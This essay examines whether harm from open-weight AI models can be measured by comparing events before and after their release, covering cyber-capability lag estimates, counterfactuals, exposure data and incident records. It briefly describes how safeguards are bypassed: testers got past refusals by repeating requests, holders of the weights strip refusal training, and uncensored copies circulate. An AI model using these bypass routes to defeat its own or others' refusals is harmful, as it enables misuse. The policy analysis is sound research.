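# Can release dates show how much harm open-weight AI models cause?

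## Open-weight releases and the argument from what happened next

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its weights (the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to an input) are public. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer or the developer's partners control, and users reach it through their services. Open-weight models include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed.

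After the release of a strong open-weight model, people judge whether publishing it was dangerous by looking at what happened next to fraud, hacking or disinformation. This comparison is easy to make because a release has an exact date and many kinds of harm leave a record, but it is much harder to interpret.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes what changes once weights are public. Users can train the model further on their own data, either to adapt it to a trade or language or to remove its safeguards. They can also run it on their own machines, which suits a hospital or bank with confidential data but prevents the developer or anyone else from monitoring for misuse. The developer cannot take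 the model back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

A closed developer has more ways to limit misuse. It can monitor requests, run classifiers (programs that flag harmful ones), ban users, repair a safeguard after someone defeats it, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, points out that all of these measures depend on control over access. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in released weights, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers didn't need to reverse it when DeepSeek's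 V4-Pro occasionally refused their hacking tasks, because they got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, either with clever prompts or by fine-tuning the model remotely, which some developers allow. For this reason, NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what closed models and older tools already allow.

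Irreversibility matters for measurement as well as for safety. A doctor who suspects that a drug is causing a rash can stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. Nobody can do this with published weights, because they are released everywhere at once and cannot be withdrawn, so there is no second observation to check the first against.

### The open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some capability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent measurements mostly cover cyberattack skills, which people worry about most.

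In July 2026, AISI released its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from what a data analyst with little security knowledge could manage to what normally takes an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, the June 2026 predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was four months. AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

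AISI treats the network result as the weaker of the two, since it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Other estimates are similar. In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on its index of cyber capability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Lyptus Research estimated a gap of about 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held" and that an open-weight model whose weights were published in November matched a closed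 one from June.

The difference between AISI's July figure and Epoch AI's October figure is not evidence that the gap widened, because the two organisations tested different models on different tasks. The lag also varies by skill. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The choice of test also affects the result. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis that compared privately held tests with public ones, found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

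A lag of half a year gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses and repair them before attackers get similar help from a model without working safeguards. No capability test can show how much harm those months prevent, so people turn to release dates.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a town lets its bars stay open until three in the morning from 1 December. Ambulance crews answer 100 calls in November and 120 in December. December also brings office parties and icy pavements, so perhaps the town would have had 115 calls under the old hours. That figure is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the change. In that case, the late hours caused 5 of the 20 extra calls and the season caused the other 15. The season is a confounder, something else that changes at around the same time and also affects the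 number of calls.

Confounders can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Say a second town extends its hours on the same day, but a walk-in clinic opens there that week and takes many of the minor injuries. The town has 100 calls in both November and December, but without the late hours it would have had 90 in December. The number of calls doesn't change, even though the late hours added 10, twice as many as in the first town.

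A before-and-after comparison subtracts the level of harm before a release from the level after it. The release's actual effect is the level after it minus the level there would have been without it. The two results are equal only if harm would have stayed the same without the release. That is a very strong assumption for AI misuse in the 2020s, because closed models keep improving and more people use them every month, whether or not anyone publishes weights.

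Two common arguments from release dates depend on this assumption. The first is that recorded harm rose after the release, so the release did damage. This requires that harm would otherwise have stayed level, like the first town's ambulance calls. The second is that the model has been out for some time and little has happened, so the danger was overstated. People often extend the second argument to say that if attackers gained little when the capability became freely available, then restricting it to closed services in the preceding months cannot have prevented much harm, so the lag offers little protection.

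That extra step is the weakest part of the argument, because a useful lag would also produce a quiet period after release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. To the extent that software makers fixed those flaws in time, an open-weight model released later would find less to exploit. An observer who saw little harm after that release might conclude that the head start had been pointless.

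The same release can be used to support both arguments within weeks. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued a little over a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out that not much had changed. Disclosures of serious software flaws then surged, and he returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), largely standing by his earlier view but "nervous about it".

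### The LLaMA test of 2023

The second argument has a credible precedent. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model meant only for researchers who applied for access. A week later someone leaked it, and it became the most capable language model the public could obtain. Many experts expected a wave of scams and disinformation. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted this in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published that March.

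They first noted that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been freely available for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use apart from one research study. They thought it unlikely that malicious use was going unreported, because plenty of non-malicious misuse had come to light, including students cheating on homework, a science fiction magazine swamped by machine-written submissions, and the news site CNET publishing investment advice full of errors. They also argued that writing lies already costs little, so a machine that lowers the cost further removes no real obstacle for a propagandist. Spammers probably face a similar limit, since their difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the scam.

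They then proposed that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious misuse stayed "conspicuously absent in the next few months".

Narayanan and Kapoor qualified their argument, writing "We could be wrong about this." They took no position on whether developers should publish weights, and called misuse only one factor in that decision. They did not say that a lack of reported misuse would prove the model harmless, but they did say that low misuse, if confirmed, would count in favour of openness. They also warned against accepting unsupported claims of misuse from companies that profit from keeping models closed.

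Naming the test in advance was a virtue, since it stops a writer from picking whichever outcome suits the conclusion. But how much a few months without reports of misuse should have changed anyone's mind depends on how likely reports would have been if the danger were real. Suppose a reader starts out thinking "serious misuse" and "hardly any" are equally likely, and that in the second case there would certainly be no reports. If serious misuse had a 90% chance of producing public reports, their absence lowers the probability of serious misuse from 50% to about 9%. If it had only a 20% chance, their absence lowers the probability only to about 44%.

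The essay's reason for expecting reports is not fully convincing. The non-malicious cases came to light largely because they were hard to miss. An editor notices a flooded inbox, and anyone can read a bad article on CNET. A fraudster tries to keep the victim from noticing, and the victim of a well-written scam email cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Malicious misuse could therefore be as common as the non-malicious kind and still be reported far less often. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have seen part of the problem, because they end the essay by demanding that companies hosting language models publish audits of how people abuse them, and that social media platforms measure how much machine-written misinformation they carry. With such audits, an absence of reports would have been much stronger evidence that malicious misuse was rare.

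GPT-J was already available to download when LLaMA leaked, so the leak could at most show the effect of moving from one freely available model to a better one. Even if little harm had followed that spring, that would have been weak evidence about the effects of much stronger models later.

### What policy rests on the answer

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of whether the government should restrict the publication of model weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took 332 public comments and reported in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks by collecting evidence, through compulsory audits if necessary, and evaluating it, partly by tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the risks grew, NTIA said,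 the government should act, possibly by restricting access to models.

A policy of this kind depends on reading the evidence correctly after each release, and NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous capability were already out. A government that wrongly blames a release for a rise in harm may deprive hospitals, small firms and researchers of useful models, but it can lift the restriction later. It cannot reverse the further releases it allows if it wrongly takes a few quiet months as reassurance. This difference favours caution only if the harm is real and large enough, which is disputed.

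President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the choice it led to has survived in substance. An executive order in early June 2026 set up government reviews of advanced models before release, without compelling companies to share information (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Open-weight models are exempt even from this voluntary scheme, although officials told companies in August that they were considering including them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). The US government treats Chinese open-weight models separately, as a matter of access and procurement. By mid-October it had neither banned them outright nor put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign firms (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026).

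The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) continues a form of monitoring by testing open-weight models. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released, though well behind the strongest closed American models. Policy on open-weight models remains contested. On 2 December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

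NTIA also wanted the government to maintain indicators and thresholds, so that officials would know beforehand what evidence should change their minds. It is unclear whether any exist for open-weight models. The 2026 review framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish which models it covers.

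## Deciding which effect to estimate and when it begins

The town with the late bars had one obvious alternative, which was to keep its old closing time. A model release has several, and estimates of its harm can differ more than tenfold depending on which one the researcher has in mind. Any study therefore has to start by fixing its target effect, the exact difference between two courses of events that it sets out to estimate. (Statisticians call this the estimand.)

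Let H₁(t) be the number of harmful incidents in month t with the release, and H₀(t) the number in the same month without it. The target effect over a period is the sum of H₁(t) − H₀(t) over the months in that period. After the release, police reports and other records can only contain H₁, so the researcher has to reconstruct H₀. To do that, the researcher must first define what "without the release" means.

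### What "without the release" can mean

Instead of releasing a model's weights now, the developer might never publish them while everyone else carries on as before, publish them later, or offer the model only as a closed service. People who argue about open-weight AI in general often have a much bigger change in mind, in which nobody publishes the weights of models that strong.

Suppose a country records 300 cases of some kind of fraud each month, and the release of an open-weight model with a new capability raises that to 320. Suppose also that a rival would have published an equally capable model three months later. From the fourth month on, there would have been 320 cases a month either way, so the release caused 20 extra cases a month for three months, or 60 in total. In general, if a capability adds *a* cases a month and a release brings it forward by *d* months, the release causes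 *a* × *d* cases.

Here is the same release measured against four alternatives. In every row but the first, the rival publishes its equal model after three months.

| What would have happened instead | Extra incidents in the first year |
|---|---|
| Nobody publishes a model of that strength | 12 × 20 = 240 |
| The developer never publishes this model | 3 × 20 = 60 |
| The developer offers it only as a closed service, and offenders who get past the safeguards still cause 5 extra incidents a month | 3 × 15 = 45 |
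| The developer publishes it one month later | 1 × 20 = 20 |

The recorded series is identical in all four rows. An analyst who averages over the whole year and reports a lasting rise of 20 a month has estimated the effect of there being open models of that strength. That effect may be worth knowing, but it is different from the effect of one company's decision.

The effects of individual releases also don't add up to their combined effect. Suppose two more rivals publish equal models after six and nine months. Cancelling only the original release would prevent 60 incidents, and cancelling any one of the three rivals' releases would prevent none, because an equal model would already be out. Cancelling all four would prevent 240 in the first year. A company weighing its own release has a fair case for counting only that release's effect, while a government that could bind every developer should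 use the combined effect.

Delays of a few months are realistic. Zhipu AI published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, and its Chinese competitor Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These models are not equally strong, but it would be strange to assume that if any one of them had not been released, no comparable open model would ever have appeared.

A release can affect how soon rival models arrive. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone train other models on its outputs. If competitors used R1 to catch up sooner, an equal model would have taken longer to appear without it than the observed gap suggests, and the simple calculation underestimates the harm the release caused.

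The row for the closed service depends heavily on how well the safeguards work, so a forecast ought to state what it assumes about them. For example, a forecast might estimate yearly deaths from open-weight models that can help amateurs make biological weapons, relative to a world where nobody publishes such models and closed ones have high-quality safeguards. This counterfactual is clear but demanding. The forecast covers a whole class of models, so the deaths can't be attributed to a single release. It also attributes to open weights nearly all the help that attackers get from AI. If attackers could regularly trick closed models into helping, some of the same deaths would occur anyway and the forecast would be too high.

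### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk, or added harm, a few months before NTIA judged open-weight models by that standard. Its 25 authors include Narayanan, who wrote the LLaMA essay with Kapoor, and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, two companies with an interest in open models.

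1. Name the threat. The analyst specifies the misuse, how an offender would carry it out, and what resources that offender has, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Phishing and disinformation, for example, are older than any language model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing certain images.
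4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The comparison can be with the world as it stands or with a more restricted release of the same model. For a restricted release, the analyst has to examine how well the closed model's safeguards actually work.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with help from open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

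Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They note that these six studies are insufficient on their own to show that open models increase risk, but that the gaps don't make the studies wrong.

The researchers also assessed two threats themselves. One was the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had capable tools for this, such as programs that feed software random inputs until it fails. Defenders could use the same tools on their own systems and pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and judged the marginal risk low. They were judging the models of early 2024, and the open-weight models that AISI tested in 2026 are far stronger.

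Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, finding a considerable marginal risk and little prospect of an easy defence. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But users could tune open image models to depict a particular person, and amateurs could then run the tuned models on a laptop or phone. Closed services could enforce at least some restrictions. There were also documented victims.

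The framework's judgements of "low" and "considerable" apply to a type of misuse and don't include a start date, period or number, which a study of release dates needs. Its authors also point out that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, so it can't determine whether a model should be published.

A usable target effect has to be much more specific. For DeepSeek-R1, it might be the number of email frauds that businesses in the United States suffered between February and July 2025, minus the number they would have suffered if DeepSeek had offered R1 only through its website and its paid interface for programmers. A reader could reasonably object to the choice of crime, country or months, but the definition makes those choices clear.

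### Harm done with the model and harm the model adds

In the earlier example, a country's fraud rises from 300 to 320 incidents a month. If investigators could identify the tool behind every case and traced 120 of the 320 to the new model, attributing 120 additional frauds a month to the model would overstate its effect, because total fraud rose by only 20. In the other 100 cases, the offenders would have switched from another tool, perhaps an older open model or a closed one whose safeguards they had learned to evade.

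Police can use the 120 to see which tool to study, but only the 20 is an effect of the release on the amount of fraud, and only in the months before a rival would have caught up.

This matters for one of the clearest findings about open-weight misuse. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which fits with what Kapoor and colleagues concluded about intimate imagery. This finding is about which tools offenders use. Estimating the number of additional images would also require knowing how many the same offenders would have made with other tools. They would probably have made a good deal fewer, because users can readily customise open image models and closed services have much more control over how theirs are used.

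Switching can also make a release look beneficial. If offenders leave a closed service for an open model that nobody monitors, the closed company will ban fewer accounts and report less misuse, even if total fraud stays the same or rises. A study of total harm therefore needs a record of victims or losses regardless of which tool offenders used.

Estimating total harm also has the advantage of including a release's benefits to defenders. Kapoor and colleagues describe language models that extend the reach of tools for finding software flaws and help analysts understand malware. If a release helps defenders more than attackers, its effect on total harm is negative, which a count of crimes committed with the model could not show.

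### When a release begins

A model's release can have at least six dates: a leak, the announcement, the first access through a hosted service, the publication of the weights, the appearance of modified copies, and the point when many people are using the model. The right start date for a study depends on the target effect. A study that compares open release with a closed version of the same model should start when the weights are published, since hosted access would have existed anyway. A study that compares release with no model at all should start at the first access of any kind.

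Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after it made the hosted model available. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October 2026 that people could use the model through the company's apps and programming interface, and promised the full weights by 4 November. The programmer Simon Willison tried the hosted model that day and confirmed that the weights were not yet out (Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The weights followed on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that anyone could get them from Hugging Face. Barring a leak, nobody could have committed a crime with downloaded weights during those 12 days, so any rise in harm in that time must have another cause. However, 12 days provide very little data, and the announcement gave attackers and defenders time to prepare.

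DeepSeek-R1 had a longer lead-up. DeepSeek (2024) put a preview called R1-Lite on its website on 20 November 2024 and said that open-source models would follow. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released the weights, the full model on its website and programming interface, and six smaller "distilled" models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Because these were all released on the same day, no before-and-after comparison can separate the effect of the large model's weights from that of the website or the small models.

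Most people didn't notice R1 immediately after its release. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) counted posts containing "deepseek" or "deep seek" from 17 communities on the social network Bluesky between 1 January and 1 March 2025. Shortly after 20 January, the number of posts rose slightly in the groups closest to the technology, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers. It stayed largely flat in the other groups until 27 January. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and that day the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value.

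Huynh and colleagues took 27 January as the date of peak public attention from the app rankings, the markets and the press, and did not derive it from the posts. The posts agree with it fairly well. In ten of the eleven groups with enough data for a reliable fit, activity peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days later. Even so, talking about a model is not using it, and Bluesky's users are hardly a sample of the world's fraudsters. A skilled criminal who follows AI closely might have downloaded R1 on the first evening, whereas someone who learned of it from the news would have started a week later at the earliest. (Publicity can also raise the number of reported crimes without any change in crime, which is a separate problem.)

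An error of one week in the start date can change the estimate. Suppose R1 added 20 incidents a week from 27 January. A researcher who assumes the effect began on 20 January and compares the next four weeks with the weeks before will include one week with no effect, and will find an average rise of 15 a week. With monthly data the same mistake would be hard to notice. The researcher must not try both dates and keep the one that gives the more striking result.

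The late-January surge in users was for DeepSeek's app, which reached the top of the App Store and runs on the company's own computers. A closed release of R1 could have produced the same app, the same headlines and much the same surge. If the target effect is the difference between open and closed release, it excludes harm done through the app, even though the app made R1 famous. Closed models released in the same weeks make the effect even harder to isolate.

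### What it took to run Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's release has an even clearer official date. The model's licence gives 23 July 2024 (Meta, 2024), and IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant* announced hosted access for the same day. But the GenAI360 newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that a copy of almost 820 gigabytes (GB) had leaked from a Hugging Face repository before the launch. A file of that size takes about 18 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, a fairly ordinary speed for a home connection.

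Running it was the harder part. The model has 405 billion parameters. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each one takes two bytes, so the weights alone need 810 GB of fast memory. A standard AI server of the time held eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total, so Meta's engineers had to spread the model over 16 chips in two machines (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

Compressing the weights to 8 bits per parameter reduces them to 405 GB, which fits on one such server. The software company Neural Magic (2024) dated its 8-bit copy 6 August, two weeks after the release, and reported that it kept 98.7% of the original's average score on a set of standard tests. At 4 bits the weights take about 203 GB, and NVIDIA showed that a 4-bit version fits on two of its newer H200 chips. The best graphics cards for home computers had 24 GB in 2024, so an enthusiast would still have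 needed nine of them to hold the weights, and more to run the model.

Retraining a model to remove its safeguards normally takes much more memory than running it. Engineers at Snowflake, a data company, combined several memory-saving methods to retrain the 405B model on a single server with eight H100s. This took considerable engineering, which a fraudster would have had to copy unless someone else shared the result.

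Money was probably not the main obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues quote an early 2024 cloud price of $1.80 an hour for the A100, an older Nvidia chip that also has 80 GB of memory. Sixteen A100s would cost about $29 an hour, which an organised gang could easily afford. The gang would also need a cloud company willing to rent it two machines, and someone able to set up a model across them.

So early misuse of the 405B weights, if there was any, most likely came from fairly capable groups. Amateurs had easier options, such as a hosted version or the two smaller models that Meta released on the same day, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smallest needs only about 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter. If some type of amateur crime had jumped in August 2024, the 405B weights would be an unlikely cause. No rise in harm that autumn would be equally weak evidence that the model's abilities were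 harmless, because few people could yet use them privately. The model was strong for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* profile ranks it second among the 67 models that the institute tracked when it came out.

Hardware did not delay amateurs' use of R1's distilled models the way it delayed their use of the 405B model. The distilled models ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest runs on an ordinary laptop. In DeepSeek's own tests, the smallest model solved 28.9% of the problems from a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, though skill at competition mathematics is weak evidence of skill at fraud.

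The top models are getting larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost seven times as many as Meta's model. It uses only about 104 billion of them at each step, which makes it faster, but a computer normally has to keep all of them in memory. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 GB, more than two servers with eight H100s each can hold.

Slow uptake changes the timing of the effect more than its total size. In the earlier example, the capability added 20 frauds a month and a rival was three months behind. If the harm instead builds up gradually, there might be 5 extra frauds in the first month, 10 in the second, 15 in the third and 20 a month from then on. If the rival's model would have spread at the same pace, the earlier release adds 5, 10, 15, 15, 10 and 5 frauds over the first six months and none after that. The total is still 60, but no month has more than 15 of them,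 so the effect is harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. A study that covered only the first three months would capture half the effect.

### Measuring who had the model

People may start using a model months after its release, so a study needs a measure of exposure, meaning how much the model could affect a group of people or a type of harm.

Download counts are the easiest usage data to get. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal weekly records, which start in June 2020 and are more precise than its public counts. Researchers can compare these records with weekly counts of harm. But downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a company may download a model once and then serve it to any number of customers, and some people get their copies from other sites, such as ModelScope. Automated systems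 also download the same files repeatedly, which inflates the totals, especially for small models. The report nevertheless finds that downloads correlate strongly with all the other usage data available, so they are a reasonable guide to which models are popular and when.

Data on hosted use is closer to what a researcher wants, because it records people running the model. Hosting companies know which open-weight models their customers use, but outsiders would generally need their cooperation to see the figures. The data also leaves out anyone who runs a model privately, which an offender who fears detection has good reason to do.

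A third option is to count the copies whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. These are more closely tied to misuse than ordinary downloads are, although people also make and use them for legitimate research or because refusals annoy them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with the number of new ones growing from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found only 3,471 originals, but other users had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average. Including the repackaged versions would bring that total to about 11,800. The lower count in the second study isn't evidence of a decline, because counting repackaged copies as new models can more than triple the result.

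Some copies also matter more than others. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, yet only about 8% had more than 10,000. A few popular copies must account for most of the downloads, so the date when a good copy appears probably matters more than the number of copies.

The security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning firm Censys tried to observe use directly. They looked for computers that anyone could reach over the internet and that were running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such computers in 130 countries over 293 days. The population was less steady than that total suggests. The scans detected 36% of the machines only once, while the 13% detected more than a hundred times accounted for about 76% of all observations.

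Most of these installations ran models far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compression formats were 4-bit. Llama was the most common family, mostly because of its smaller models. This supports the conclusion from the memory calculation that people running models on their own machines rarely run the largest ones. At least 201 installations, about 0.1% of the total, had instructions for the model to ignore its safety training. The true number may be higher, because the scans could detect only instructions that the machines revealed.

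The survey misses a lot of private use. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and a scan can detect an installation only if its owner changes that setting. A careful criminal wouldn't change it. The survey therefore probably overrepresents owners who are careless or willing to share access, and its figures can't be used to estimate all private use.

Researchers can also easily mistake exposure for harm. SentinelLABS counted reachable machines and described how attackers could abuse them. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, presents the same research as evidence that criminals were already exploiting thousands of models, and classifies it as an incident that had caused harm. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views, but anyone who used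 the monitor to count harmful incidents before and after a release would include this survey of installed software in the total.

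## Choosing a harm series and correcting for late and rising reports

Once a study has a target effect, a start date and a measure of exposure, it needs a harm series, meaning a count of harmful events, or of reports of them, at regular intervals. Every such series counts what people or programs recorded, and a model release can change how much they record without changing how much harm occurs.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and how often someone notices the harm and reports it. A raw count of incidents is roughly the product of all three, so a release can raise the count by increasing use, making use more dangerous, or only making people report more. Harm itself rises only in the first two cases.

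Governments don't yet supply better data. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law applies to a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required incident reports specifically about AI.

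### What puts a case on record

Researchers therefore have to work with series that other people keep for other purposes.

| Series | What creates a record | Main problem around a release date |
|---|---|---|
| News-based incident monitors | A journalist publishes a story, and a person or program labels it as AI harm | News about the release draws more coverage to AI |
| Police and consumer fraud reports | A victim notices the fraud and complains | Complaints arrive late and rarely identify a model |
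| Hotline reports of child sexual abuse images | An online company or a member of the public finds an image | One company's decision to scan more files can raise the total |
| Company threat reports | A provider detects misuse of its own service and publishes it | Private use of open weights is missing |
| Malicious email scored by a text detector | A filter catches an email, and a program judges its wording | The series shows AI's share of email, not the number of victims |

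The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the best-known news-based monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The OECD says this process reduces around 1,000 AI-related events a day to 10 to 30 incidents and hazards.

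The OECD has used this procedure since November 2024. Before then it used older machine-learning techniques, and it has been relabelling the earlier records to match. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so anyone who compares the two releases using a mixture of old and new labels could mistake an effect of the new method for an increase in harm. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a long-running scandal can count more than once.

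The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit cases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which used the database to study how people respond to AI harms, cautions that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost all from reports in English. It adds that such data typically reflect "reporting behaviour more than occurrence". Merging databases doesn't solve the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which drew 1,331 child-related incidents from three databases, notes that different databases may record related events separately. Slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event to report.

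The entries also differ widely in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries they found for 2025 together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of those cases must come from a few entries that each summarise many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. An analyst who counts entries would therefore find a sixfold rise, while one who counts cases would find a rise of at least 5,000-fold.

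Fraud complaints are closer to the harm itself. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) cites figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, showing that consumers reported over $12.5 billion in fraud losses in 2024, 25% more than the year before. A yearly total can't show whether the rise began before or after the release of Llama 3.1 405B, which was out for only the last five months of 2024.

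Victims also seldom know whether a criminal used AI. Take phishing, in which messages trick people into handing over passwords or money. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry report that found signs of AI in 82.6% of phishing emails. It also cites reported losses of just over $10.3 million in 2025 from phishing that involved language models, less than a thousandth of the fraud losses consumers had reported to the Commission the year before. Phishing is only one kind of fraud and most of it fails, but such a wide gap between the two shares suggests that few losses are attributed to AI. A study of total fraud doesn't use AI labels, so missing or changing labels can't affect its result.

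Hotline data have a different weakness because they depend on what companies detect. In the United States, online companies send most of the reports of child sexual abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. If a large company starts scanning files it never checked before, reports jump that month even if nobody has made a new image. An offender who makes images on a home computer and never shares them may not appear in the data.

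Companies' own threat reports depend even more on how much effort the company puts into detection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which combines several series into one index of AI incidents, warns that disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic vary with the companies' investment in detection and that their criteria may change. A rise in banned accounts can therefore mean more crime, better detection, or both. The reports also include harm that the company prevented.

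### Scoring email by its wording

Email filters record malicious emails whether or not a victim reports them or a journalist covers them. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) used such a record to measure how much malicious email is written by language models. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. The detectors are programs that use an email's text to estimate whether a language model wrote it.

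Nobody can be certain whether a person or a language model wrote a particular email, so the researchers measured the detectors' errors in two other ways. They assumed that people wrote practically all email before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and counted anything a detector flagged from the months before then as a false alarm. They also generated emails with various language models to see how the detectors handled machine-written text.

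All three detectors showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's launch. Using the most precise one, Hao and colleagues estimated that in April 2025 models wrote at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of the business email compromise emails, in which a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment.

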